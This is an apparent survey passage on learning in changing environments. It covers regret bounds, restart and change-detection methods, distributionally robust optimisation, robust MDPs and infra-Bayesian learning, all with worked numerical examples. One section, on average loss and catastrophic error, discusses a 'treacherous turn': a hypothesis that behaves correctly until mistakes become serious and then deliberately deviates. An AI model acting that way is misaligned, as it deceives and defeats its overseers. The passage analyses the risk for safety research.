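Suppose a learner is estimating a quantity that rises by 0.001 per step, and each observation includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner averages the last w observations, noise contributes an error of about 1/√w. The oldest of these observations is out of date by about 0.001w, which is an upper limit on the error from drift. The total error is therefore roughly

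1/√w + 0.001w

| Observations averaged (w) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The total is smallest near w = 63, at about 0.19. A learner with a million stored observations can't get below this by averaging more of them. Observing more often would help, because the quantity would then drift less between observations.

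If the drift is δ per step, the best window is (1/(2δ))^(2/3) observations long, and the error is about 1.9 × δ^(1/3). The drift therefore has to become eight times slower to halve the error. Over T steps, the errors add up to about 1.9 × δ^(1/3) × T, which equals 1.9 × Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where Δ = δT is the total change over the period.

### Limits on every learner

The same expression appears in the theory of bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. In 2014, Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret (the shortfall against the best arm in each round) that grows more slowly than Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), where the variation budget Δ is the limit on how much the arms' expected rewards can change in total.

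An example with a million rounds, divided into 100 blocks of 10,000, shows why. In each block, one arm gives 1 point with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51, and a coin toss at the start of the block decides which is which. Even after 5,000 pulls of each arm, the random error in comparing them is as large as the difference between them. The learner therefore spends much of every block on the worse arm, and the next coin toss makes what it learned useless. It loses a few thousand points in total, although the total change is at most about 1. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, 1^(1/3) × 1,000,000^(2/3) = 10,000. The learner would detect a larger difference between the arms more easily and would lose less from a smaller one.

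Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, also use a second rate, for environments that change seldom but abruptly. Let L be the number of stretches during which nothing changes. In a fixed environment, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A learner that starts afresh at the beginning of each stretch, when all stretches are equally long, has a regret of about

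L × √(T/L) = √(LT)

Which rate is lower depends on the kind of change. With a million rounds and nine jumps of 0.5, √(LT) is about 3,200 and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 16,500. If the rewards instead move by a millionth in every round, every round counts as a new stretch, so √(LT) is a million, the same as the maximum possible loss, while Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) is 10,000.

Neither rate guarantees much if change never slows down. If the environment drifts at a constant rate, Δ is proportional to T, and so is Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), so the learner's average loss per round never approaches zero. If the environment can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, attribute this result to a 2015 paper by Besbes and co-authors.

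### Windows, restarts and change detection

Three simple methods limit the influence of old data. A sliding window uses only the last w observations. Discounting multiplies the weight of every old observation by a number slightly below 1 at each step. At fixed intervals, a restart discards everything learned so far and runs an ordinary algorithm from the beginning.

All three keep forgetting even when nothing has changed. Suppose a learner restarts every w rounds. It has to relearn the environment T/w times, at a cost of about √w each time, and each change can spoil at most one block of w rounds. Its regret is then about

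T/√w + Lw

With a million rounds and L = 10, the best w is about 1,360, so the learner restarts more than 700 times even though the environment changes only nine times. By this formula its regret is about 40,000, compared with 3,200 for a learner that restarts only when the environment changes. Wei and Luo report that fixed windows, fixed discounting and fixed restarts all give a regret rate of L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even if the designer knows L.

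To avoid unnecessary restarts, a learner can use change detection, comparing recent observations with earlier ones and restarting only if the difference is too large for noise to explain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the alarm threshold is three standard errors, a jump of 0.5 takes about 36 new observations to detect, and a jump of 0.05 takes about 3,600. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, each of which makes the learner discard good data. In a bandit problem, the learner must also keep exploring arms that look bad to notice if they improve.

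### Learning without a known variation budget

The best window or restart interval depends on L or Δ, which a designer seldom knows. One solution is to run several restart schedules and learn which works best. Yang and colleagues do this for a seller who posts one price per period and sees only the revenue at that price. A second algorithm gives more weight to the schedules that have earned more. This kind of solution can add a lot of regret. According to Wei and Luo, an earlier version for Markov decision processes (MDPs) adds about T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds. That is more than three times the 10,000 that a variation budget of 1 would otherwise allow.

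Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, takes an algorithm designed for a fixed environment and runs copies of it for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 rounds, one copy runs for the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into 16 slots of 64 rounds and starts a new copy in each with a probability of about one in four. It does the same for other power-of-two lengths, with a lower probability for shorter slots. In every round, it follows the shortest copy scheduled then and pauses the others. The short copies detect large changes quickly, and the long ones detect small changes that take more data to notice.

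Each copy must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, one that is very unlikely to be too low in a stable environment. MASTER restarts if the rewards fall far short of these estimates, because the environment has probably got worse. It also restarts if a copy finishes with an average reward far above a recent estimate, because something better has probably appeared.

Wei and Luo prove that MASTER, without being given L or Δ, has regret that grows at the lower of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The result covers episodic MDPs and several kinds of bandits. For non-episodic MDPs, the algorithm must be given either L and Δ or an upper limit on how long it takes to get from any state to any other.

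### Does MASTER detect anything in practice?

Rates such as √(LT) leave out constants and logarithms, and in MASTER's case these are enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds of the two tests. The threshold for detecting an improvement is at least

54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is the permitted probability of error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the quantity that MASTER compares with this threshold can never exceed 1. For a million rounds, the threshold is more than 15, and the test cannot succeed whatever happens in the environment. The threshold for detecting a deterioration is a third as high, which is still above 5.

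Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that both tests can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion. By the same formula, the test for deterioration alone could start to work at about 80 million. Both figures assume the most favourable conditions, including a permitted error probability close to 1. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum rises to 143 billion. Below the minimum, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random, because it still starts new copies at random times.

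MASTER's regret bound has the same problem. Over a million rounds, regret can't exceed a million, but the full formula gives about 1.4 billion. The bound only becomes informative above about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, while the Atari experiments described earlier ran for 200 million frames.

None of this contradicts Wei and Luo's theorem, which concerns how regret grows for very large T, and an algorithm can do much better than its bound. But Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated bandits with occasional jumps, and methods that restarted after detecting a change consistently outperformed both MASTER and random restarts. A designer who expects a few abrupt changes therefore has better evidence for a specialised detector than for MASTER, the more general method.

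### Restarts that keep some knowledge

A restart discards what the agent has learned, including whatever remains true after a change. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce this waste in RestartQ-UCB. This version of Q-learning starts with high estimates for every action, so that the agent tries them all, and resets those estimates on a fixed schedule. Its regret grows at the T^(2/3) rate.

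The partial restart raises each estimate only by the most that the true value could have changed under the variation budget. If an estimate is 3, the maximum possible value is 20, and the budget allows a change of at most 2, the new estimate is 5 instead of 20. The agent then needs much less experience to rule out bad actions.

The adaptive restart compares the reward the agent can expect from continuing with the reward it can expect from restarting. The agent records its reward during its first period of learning, its best reward since then over a period of the same length, and its current reward. Suppose these are 20, 80 and 50, and ten periods remain. Continuing should earn 10 × 50 = 500, while restarting should earn 20 + 9 × 80 = 740, so the agent restarts. With only one period left, continuing should earn 50 and restarting 20, so the agent continues. A third version, the selective restart,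 changes only the estimates that led up to a surprising result.

Compared with RestartQ-UCB, the best versions reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 91% in one where rewards are hard to find. Nonaka and colleagues tested them only in these two simulated settings. The partial restart requires knowing the variation budget, and the adaptive restart requires knowing how much time is left. Because the adaptive restart relies on the agent's own rewards, it can miss a new opportunity that leaves those rewards unchanged.

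### Guarantees for every interval

Another approach is to require low static regret over every interval, instead of only over the whole period. In the earlier sequence of heads, heads, tails, tails, a learner that always guesses heads has a static regret of 0 over all four rounds but 2 over the last two. A learner with low regret over every interval would have to switch to tails soon after the change, without being told when it happened.

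*Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to achieve this. Many base learners start at different times, each assigned to one interval, and another algorithm combines their choices according to recent performance. A schedule keeps roughly log T learners active, where T is the number of rounds, or about 20 for a million rounds. Earlier work guarantees a regret of about √(|I| log T) on every interval I of length |I|. If the T rounds divide into L equal stretches, these regrets add up to about √(LT log T), which is close to the best rate for abrupt changes.

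This guarantee grows with the length of the interval even if the loss function never changes. Xie and colleagues give the first algorithm whose interval regret depends instead on the total change in the gradient of the loss (its slope at each possible choice) from round to round. If the loss function changes only once in 10,000 rounds, this total does not grow as the interval around that change gets longer. Random noise in each round's loss also counts as change, so the improvement is greatest when the loss is stable and nearly free of noise.

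These results assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that the learner receives its gradient in every round. A bandit learner receives only the reward of the arm it chose, so it lacks the feedback to evaluate all its base learners. According to Wei and Luo, combining learners in this way works very well with full feedback but gives weaker guarantees with partial feedback. MASTER therefore follows one copy at a time instead of searching for the best one.

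### The cost of recomputing values

Even a learner that knows exactly what has changed may need a long time to work out the consequences. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Peng and Papadimitriou (2024) consider an MDP in which the reward or transition probabilities change for a single action in a single state. They prove that keeping the values of all states up to date can take time almost proportional to the number of states.

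One change can have wide effects, as when a bridge closes on a road network. The travel time to the capital changes for every town whose best route used the bridge. Some of these towns will switch to other routes, so adding a fixed delay to every travel time would give wrong answers. The theorem is stronger than this example, because it shows that however the map is stored, some cases still require most of the work of updating these times.

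The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which is roughly the conjecture that no algorithm can solve all logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Many computer scientists accept SETH, but it is a stronger claim than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. A faster method of updating values that worked for every MDP would refute SETH.

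Peng and Papadimitriou also show that adding a new action is considerably easier than changing an existing one. A plausible reason is that a new action can only raise the optimal values, while changing an existing action can also lower them. Gerogiannis and colleagues use the main result to argue for restarts, since continuous adaptation may take as much work as starting again. However, the result applies to the worst case, and many changes in practice affect only a few nearby states.

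### Regret under unpredictable jumps

The variation-budget results allow for any pattern of change within the budget. Kruijssen, of the Allora Foundation, studies a more specific case, in which the environment jumps at random moments and past data contain no information about the direction or size of the next jump. If there are on average λ jumps per step, and the learner's expected loss just after a jump exceeds that of the best predictor by ρ, then

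expected regret ≥ ρλT − a constant

With a jump every ten steps and ρ = 0.5, the learner loses at least 0.05 per step on average, however long it runs. The theorem covers every learning rule that relies on past data, no matter how often it retrains. The bound is consistent with the √(LT) rate, because jumps at a constant rate make L, and therefore √(LT), proportional to T.

Another theorem shows that, between jumps, ERM approaches the best possible predictor, so the remaining loss comes from missing information, not poor learning. The proof assumes that the model trains only on data collected since the latest jump. A real learner would first have to detect the jump, and a model trained on its whole history would keep averaging over conditions that no longer hold.

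Kruijssen proposes using a swarm of models. Each member is a copy of a trained model whose coefficients accumulate small random changes, or "mutations". Mutation makes most members worse, but after a jump, one of them may happen to be close to the new optimum. His fourth theorem is that the best member's expected excess loss after a jump is lower than the original model's and approaches zero as the swarm grows. He concludes that a swarm can break the linear regret bound.

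### Why the swarm does not escape the bound

The theorem about swarms compares the original model with whichever member turns out to be best after the jump. A swarm can contain a good model without anyone knowing beforehand which one it is. In Kruijssen's tests, the best member of swarms with at least eight mutated models had an average loss below the level set by random noise, which no forecaster could achieve in advance. He explains that choosing the smallest loss afterwards favours members whose errors happen to match the noise.

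A usable system has to produce one forecast before the outcome is known, so Kruijssen averages the members' forecasts, giving more weight to members that have recently done well. The combined forecast depends only on past data and on random mutations, which contain no information about the next jump. Under squared loss, replacing this forecast with its average over all possible mutations can't increase the expected loss, and that average depends only on past data. His lower bound therefore applies to the combined forecast. Combining models may reduce ρ and so slow the growth of regret, but regret still grows in proportion to T.

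In Kruijssen's bound, if the swarm is finite, the regret of even the best member chosen in hindsight grows linearly with time, because jumps keep occurring and each adds an average loss above zero. Making that loss small may also take an impractical number of models. If a mutation has a one in ten chance of bringing any single coefficient close enough to its new value, about one member in 10,000 will be close on four coefficients, and one in 10²⁰ on twenty. Kruijssen acknowledges this problem and suggests concentrating mutations on the few directions that most affect a model's output.

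He tested the idea on artificial data from a linear equation with four coefficients that jumped at random. Two swarms of 32 models ran for 1,000 steps, one with mutations and one without. The mutated swarm contained the best model after 70 of 88 jumps, and its combined forecast also had a lower average loss. The advantage was greatest when the mutations drifted about as fast as the environment. Slower mutations did little harm, but much faster ones made the forecasts worse.

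The comparison favours the mutated swarm because the unmutated models trained on their entire history at every step. When Kruijssen demonstrated his theorem about linear regret, he trained a model on only the last 40 steps to avoid errors from stale data. When coefficients follow a random walk, the squared error from stale data grows in proportion to the length of the record, so by the end of the test it would be roughly 25 times as large for a model trained on all 1,000 steps as for one trained on the last 40. The mutations may therefore have compensated for the stale data. A swarm of unmutated models with different window lengths would be a fairer comparison.

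The mixing method comes from the Allora Network, a decentralised system that combines many models' forecasts. Kruijssen suggests that mutation could improve such networks. He leaves tests on neural networks and real data to future work, along with a controller that would adjust the mutation rate when the speed of change is unknown.

### Predictable change

Some changes follow a pattern, and a learner that finds the pattern can adjust before the change happens. De Silva and colleagues call this prospective learning. The learner produces a separate predictor for each future moment, and its objective is the loss over that future. Their version of ERM takes time as an additional input. They prove that its loss approaches the lowest achievable under certain conditions on how the data arise. For example, it can learn to guess 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps on their alternating process.

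Time is useful as an input only if the family of predictors can express the right pattern. A table with a separate prediction for each date gives no predictions for dates missing from the training data, but a rule based on whether a step is odd or even still applies to future steps, as long as the alternation continues.

The filed coin, whose probability of heads rises by 0.001 per toss, shows both the benefit and the risk of extrapolating a trend. After 400 tosses, the share of heads in the last 100 would suggest a probability of about 85% for the next toss, but a straight line fitted to the data would give the correct 90%. The same line predicts a probability above 100% after toss 500, so the trend can't continue past that point.

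In reinforcement learning, developers often want to estimate how well a new policy would perform in future from data that other policies collected. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) assumes that performance changes from episode to episode but that the rule for how it changes stays fixed. The probabilities of a policy's performance in the following episode then depend only on its current performance and on which policy runs next.

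The OPEN method first estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode by reweighting the recorded actions according to how likely the new policy would be to take them. It then estimates how that performance changes from one episode to the next and applies the same relation repeatedly to predict future performance. For example, if the estimates were 100, 90 and 81, the next prediction would be about 73.

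The second step needs another correction, because the policy that collected the data may have caused some of the change. In the paper's example, a robot earns 8 for completing a task by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and reduces later rewards for both. If the robot mostly ran while the data was collected, the estimated reward for walking would fall from day to day, although it would have stayed at 8 had the robot walked. OPEN therefore also gives more weight to transitions that followed actions the new policy would have chosen.

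Chandak and colleagues report that OPEN often predicted performance significantly better than earlier methods in simulations based on practical applications. OPEN can't evaluate actions that the old policies never took, and its central assumption may fail. Chandak and colleagues also note that arbitrary changes, even those with purely external causes, may make a useful prediction impossible. Kruijssen's jumps are an example, since no past pattern can be used to predict where the next one will go.

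### Average loss and a single catastrophic error

Better theorems about changing distributions might seem to solve much of inner alignment, the central AI safety problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. *Distributional Shifts* (2022), an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, considers this idea and begins with the argument in favour. A neural network will probably do well on average while its inputs resemble the training data, but catastrophic behaviour that was very rare in training may become common as the inputs change. Guarantees that didn't assume i.i.d. data, and that held after a finite amount of experience for a rich family of models, would then seem to solve a significant part of the problem.

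The entry's counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no computer could run in full. It considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence, gives shorter ones more initial weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It doesn't assume that the data are independent or that their distribution stays fixed. If the shortest description of the true process is K bits long, the method's total expected loss exceeds the loss from predicting with the true probabilities by at most about K bits, however long the sequence is.

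Suppose K is 1,000, and one hypothesis matches the true process's predictions exactly for a million steps, so it loses no weight relative to the truth. At step 1,000,001, when an error would be disastrous, it gives a different answer. If it has enough weight to reduce the probability assigned to the correct answer to 1 in 1,000, the extra loss is about 10 bits, well within the 1,000 bits the bound allows. A hypothesis that could tell when mistakes begin to have serious consequences could behave this way deliberately, which writers on AI safety call a treacherous turn.

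The objection is that the bounds don't rule out such hypotheses, and it isn't evidence that trained networks contain them. The same objection applies to regret bounds for changing environments. With losses between 0 and 1, an interval regret bound of √(|I| log T) is greater than 1 for a single round, so it permits the worst possible decision in any particular round. Assigning the disaster a loss of one million wouldn't help by itself, because standard regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. Ruling out the disaster would require a guarantee about that particular decision.

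## Objectives that do not assume one distribution

A regret bound measures how well a learner does at a given objective. A designer who doesn't know which distribution a system will face can also change the objective, which can change which action is best even if everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose an environment has two regimes, A and B. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 in regime A and 0 in regime B, and action 2 gives a reward of 4 in both.

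| | Expected payoff if A has probability 0.9 | Lowest expected payoff if A has probability 0.3 to 0.9 | Largest shortfall in either regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 (in B) |
| Action 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 (in A) |

If regime A has a probability of 0.9, action 1 maximises expected value. If the designer knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9, action 1's expected payoff could be as low as 3, so the maximin rule, which selects the action with the best worst-case expected payoff, selects action 2. The minimax regret rule selects action 1, because its largest possible shortfall against the alternative is smaller than action 2's.

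The maximin choice, action 2, protects against a low probability of A, but here the possible loss is larger than the gain. If the probability of A is 0.3, action 2 earns 1 more than action 1 on average, but if it is 0.9, action 2 earns 5 less. The maximin choice also depends on the bottom of the range. Action 1 has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of A is above 0.4, so with a range from 0.5 to 0.9, all three rules would pick it.

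### Optimising against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same worst-case reasoning to losses. It replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set 𝒫, a set of distributions any of which might be the true one, and looks for the decision x that achieves

min over x of [max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)]]

Z stands for everything uncertain. If 𝒫 contains only the distribution of the training data, the objective is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

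Robust optimisation, a related method, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. Kuhn and colleagues consider this too conservative for many practical purposes, because it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. DRO guards against the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, so an outcome that is improbable under all of them may have little influence, and a rare disaster is not ruled out.

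If the true distribution is in the set, the true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value that the designer calculated. How useful this guarantee is depends on how the designer builds the set. Scarf's set contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share both. For example, a quantity that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as does a quantity that is 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability.

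Many newer sets contain all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the training data. One family of measures, the φ-divergences, compares the probabilities two distributions give each outcome. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out a drawback of some φ-divergences, including the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence: an outcome with zero probability in the reference has zero probability throughout the set. If an office's past mail contained no calendar invitations, every distribution in such a set would give invitations zero probability.

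The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. To turn one distribution into another, probability has to move between outcomes. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount moved by how far it travels, adds these products, and takes the smallest total possible. Moving a probability of 0.01 from an outcome of 2 to an outcome of 50 contributes 0.01 × 48 = 0.48. A set with a radius of 0.5 allows this move even if nobody has ever observed a 50, but it does not allow moving the same probability to 500.

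*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes how a radius of zero gives the sample average and a large enough radius gives robust optimisation. In the two-regime example, suppose that the distance between A and B is 1 and that A occurred on 60% of past days. A radius of 0.3 then lets the probability of A range from 0.3 to 0.9, and maximin picks action 2.

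A radius can also be chosen statistically from past records, but it then covers only sampling error. According to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), a Wasserstein set of suitable size contains the true distribution with high confidence. With 100 independent days of records, a 95% confidence interval for the frequency of A is about 50% to 70%, and with 10,000 days it is 59% to 61%. If next year's frequency might be 30 points lower, the designer still needs a radius of 0.3, however many old records there are.

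Such a number could come from the variation between past data sets. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a convex set of distributions from several training sets and derives risk bounds that generalise the classical ones. If the frequency of A has varied between 30% and 90% from year to year, the inferred range might be 0.3 to 0.9. This range is better grounded than a guess, but it still assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the observed years.

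A larger set of distributions is safer but often leads to worse decisions in ordinary conditions. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that sets based only on a Wasserstein distance can lead to excessively costly solutions. It adds constraints that exclude implausible distributions, which works only if the designer knows something more about the distribution.

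Kuhn and colleagues also defend the worst-case rule with evidence about human preferences. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with the same colours in unknown proportions, and rhesus monkeys show a similar preference with juice rewards. This suggests that users might accept some loss of average performance in return for protection against unknown odds, though it doesn't show how much they should accept.

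### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) extends the worst-case objective to sequences of decisions. The designer specifies a set U of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over p in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]]

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation allows the best policy to be found state by state. This doesn't work for an arbitrary set U, because the transition probabilities that are worst for one state may come with favourable ones in other states. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even if U is convex. There is therefore almost certainly no efficient algorithm that solves every case.

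The usual solution is to assume rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities can vary independently from state to state. In the strictest version they also vary independently for each action in a state, and the Bellman equation for the optimal values becomes

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′)]

Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* how classical algorithms carry over to this case. Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangular assumptions make the problem tractable but are known to be conservative.

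Suppose a delivery robot travels along an exposed road and back. Each leg takes 15 minutes against the wind and 5 minutes with it. The wind blows the same way all day, so the round trip always takes 20 minutes. With a rectangular uncertainty set, the wind on each leg is a separate unknown, so the worst case is a headwind in both directions, which takes 30 minutes. If the round trip by a sheltered route takes 24 minutes, the robust policy will choose that route, even though the exposed road is faster whichever way the wind blows.

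Rectangularity also helps when the environment changes. The worst transition probabilities for a state and action depend only on the values of the states that might follow, so they are the same at every visit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the transition probabilities change at every step, as long as they stay inside the set. The designer needs only limits on how bad conditions can get, not the schedule of changes that time-indexed values require.

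The version of rectangularity also affects whether an agent should act at random. In an example from Grand-Clément, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. If p is unknown but the same for both actions, an agent that chooses between them with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If p can differ between the actions, both might lead to the bad state every time, so randomising no longer guarantees any chance of reaching the good state.

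Other sets allow some dependence between states and remain tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies one in which a few underlying factors determine all the transitions, so a change in one factor can affect many states. For the same policy, this set gave a less pessimistic estimate of the worst case than a set that varied each state separately. The designer must first identify the factors, such as the wind on the road.

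### When no hypothesis is true

A robust MDP protects an agent only if the true environment is in the set of environments the designer specified. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an agent in the real world may be unable to hold an exact description of its environment. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game and can keep the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Emmy's brain is smaller than her world, and a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy.

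This matters because Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, meaning the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start. Bayes' rule cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Without realizability, a Bayesian mixture still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, in terms of total loss. But Demski and Garrabrant list other properties that can fail. For example, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, or its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

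*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, gives an example of an agent whose predictions never settle. The agent believes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and after h heads in n tosses it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 tosses, 21 of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two-thirds, just before a run of 32 tails. By the end of that run its estimate is about one-third, and 64 heads follow. The estimate keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds, however much data the agent collects.

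A wrong model doesn't always cause such trouble. If heads and tails alternate, the same agent settles on a probability of one-half, the best description available to it. In the essay's comments, a reader questions whether an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn that it is true, since a well-chosen experiment can sometimes distinguish two hypotheses that are both too hard to compute. The reply is that such cases are contrived, and that no practical set of hypotheses is likely to contain an exact description of the universe.

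Infra-Bayesianism, which developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, replaces each precise hypothesis with a set of distributions, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent can work out that odd-numbered tosses of a coin land heads 80% of the time but has no idea what determines the even-numbered ones. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that give odd-numbered tosses an 80% chance of heads. This hypothesis is true even if the even-numbered tosses follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent.

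The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set of distributions. If each guess costs 0.6 and pays 1 when correct, guessing heads on odd tosses gains 0.2 on average. On even tosses, any guessing strategy loses at least 0.1 on average in the worst case, so the agent declines to guess. The agent does not need to assign a probability to something it knows nothing about. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.

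An agent that learns with a set of distributions needs a new update rule, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player names red or black, and wins if the ball drawn is that colour or yellow. Naming black wins with probability 60/90 whatever the proportions, while naming red could win with probability as low as 30/90. The player therefore plans to name black.

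Now the player learns, before naming a colour, that the ball is not yellow. After updating by Bayes' rule, the worst-case probability of black is 0, which occurs if the urn holds no black balls. The worst-case probability of red is 30/90, which occurs if all 60 balls of unknown colour are black. The player would therefore switch to red, although the original plan already allowed for the ball not being yellow.

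Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how infra-Bayesianism avoids such reversals. Each member of the set has two parts, a scaled probability distribution λμ and an offset b, and it assigns a reward function f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update adds the expected reward from those possibilities to the offset b. In the urn example, it adds the chance of having won with a yellow ball. Naming black is then still worth 60/90 for every mix of balls, and the player keeps to the plan. The drawback is that the agent's present choices depend on what would have happened in cases it now knows did not occur.

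The main theorems so far bound regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines regret as how far a learner's reward over T rounds falls short of the expected reward it could have guaranteed by knowing a true hypothesis. The distribution can change every round within the hypothesis's set, and can depend on what the learner has done, so the environment need not be stationary. For robust MDPs with finitely many states and T repeated episodes, the paper's regret bound grows with √T, whereas the previous bound grew with T^(2/3).

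These rates are consistent with the result that no learner can keep up with unlimited change, because the comparison is less demanding than the one used in dynamic regret. In the two-regime example, if the learner knows only that the probability of A stays between 0.3 and 0.9, low regret means earning at least about 4 per round. But a learner can consider several hypotheses at once. If one of them is that the probability stays between 0.8 and 0.9, and it is true, low regret means earning at least about 8 per round. Such a learner can therefore do well in a favourable environment and keep its guarantee in a hostile one.

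Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient and leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the √T rate. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) earlier derived upper and lower regret bounds for bandit problems with set-valued hypotheses.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In their main test, one arm of a two-armed bandit pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but was designed for the worst case across safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

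| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent outperformed only the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the correctly informed Bayesian agent. Medians leave out rare disasters, but a loss of 1,000 in 1.5% of runs averages 15 per run, so caution still lost more than it saved. The implementation handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, and the researchers say its regret still grows in proportion to time. It therefore demonstrates the decision rule and the update, but the theorems about √T regret remain untested in practice.

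### Judging an agent by the situations it met

Hindsight rationality, which Bowling and Elelimy propose in place of expected return, asks whether an agent would have done better, in the situations it actually reached, by systematically changing its behaviour. Such a change is a deviation, φ, which replaces each policy the agent picks with another one. The regret for not making it is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) × Σ_t (E[return from t with φ, given h_t] − E[return from t without φ, given h_t])

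Here h_t is the agent's actual history up to time t, and the return is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps after t. Suppose an agent's expected returns at three moments were 5, 6 and 7, and following some other policy from each moment onward would have given 6, 6 and 9. The regret for that deviation is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero over time.

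The definition places almost no restrictions on the environment. It also does not require resets, because the comparison always starts from a history that actually occurred. An agent can estimate what a deviation would have earned by reweighting its own experience, as long as it acts with some randomness. If the deviation would take an action with probability 0.5 and the agent took it with probability 0.1, the agent multiplies the resulting reward by five.

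This approach gives little weight to irreversible mistakes. In the example of the choice between endless rock-paper-scissors (left) and endless Go (right), the regret for going right appears in only one term of the sum, because every later history already contains that choice. If going left was worth 10 more, the mistake adds 10/T to the average regret after T steps, which is 0.01 after 1,000 steps. The agent can therefore still become hindsight rational. This is fair to an agent that had no way of knowing which choice was better, but an agent that ignored a clear warning receives the same score.

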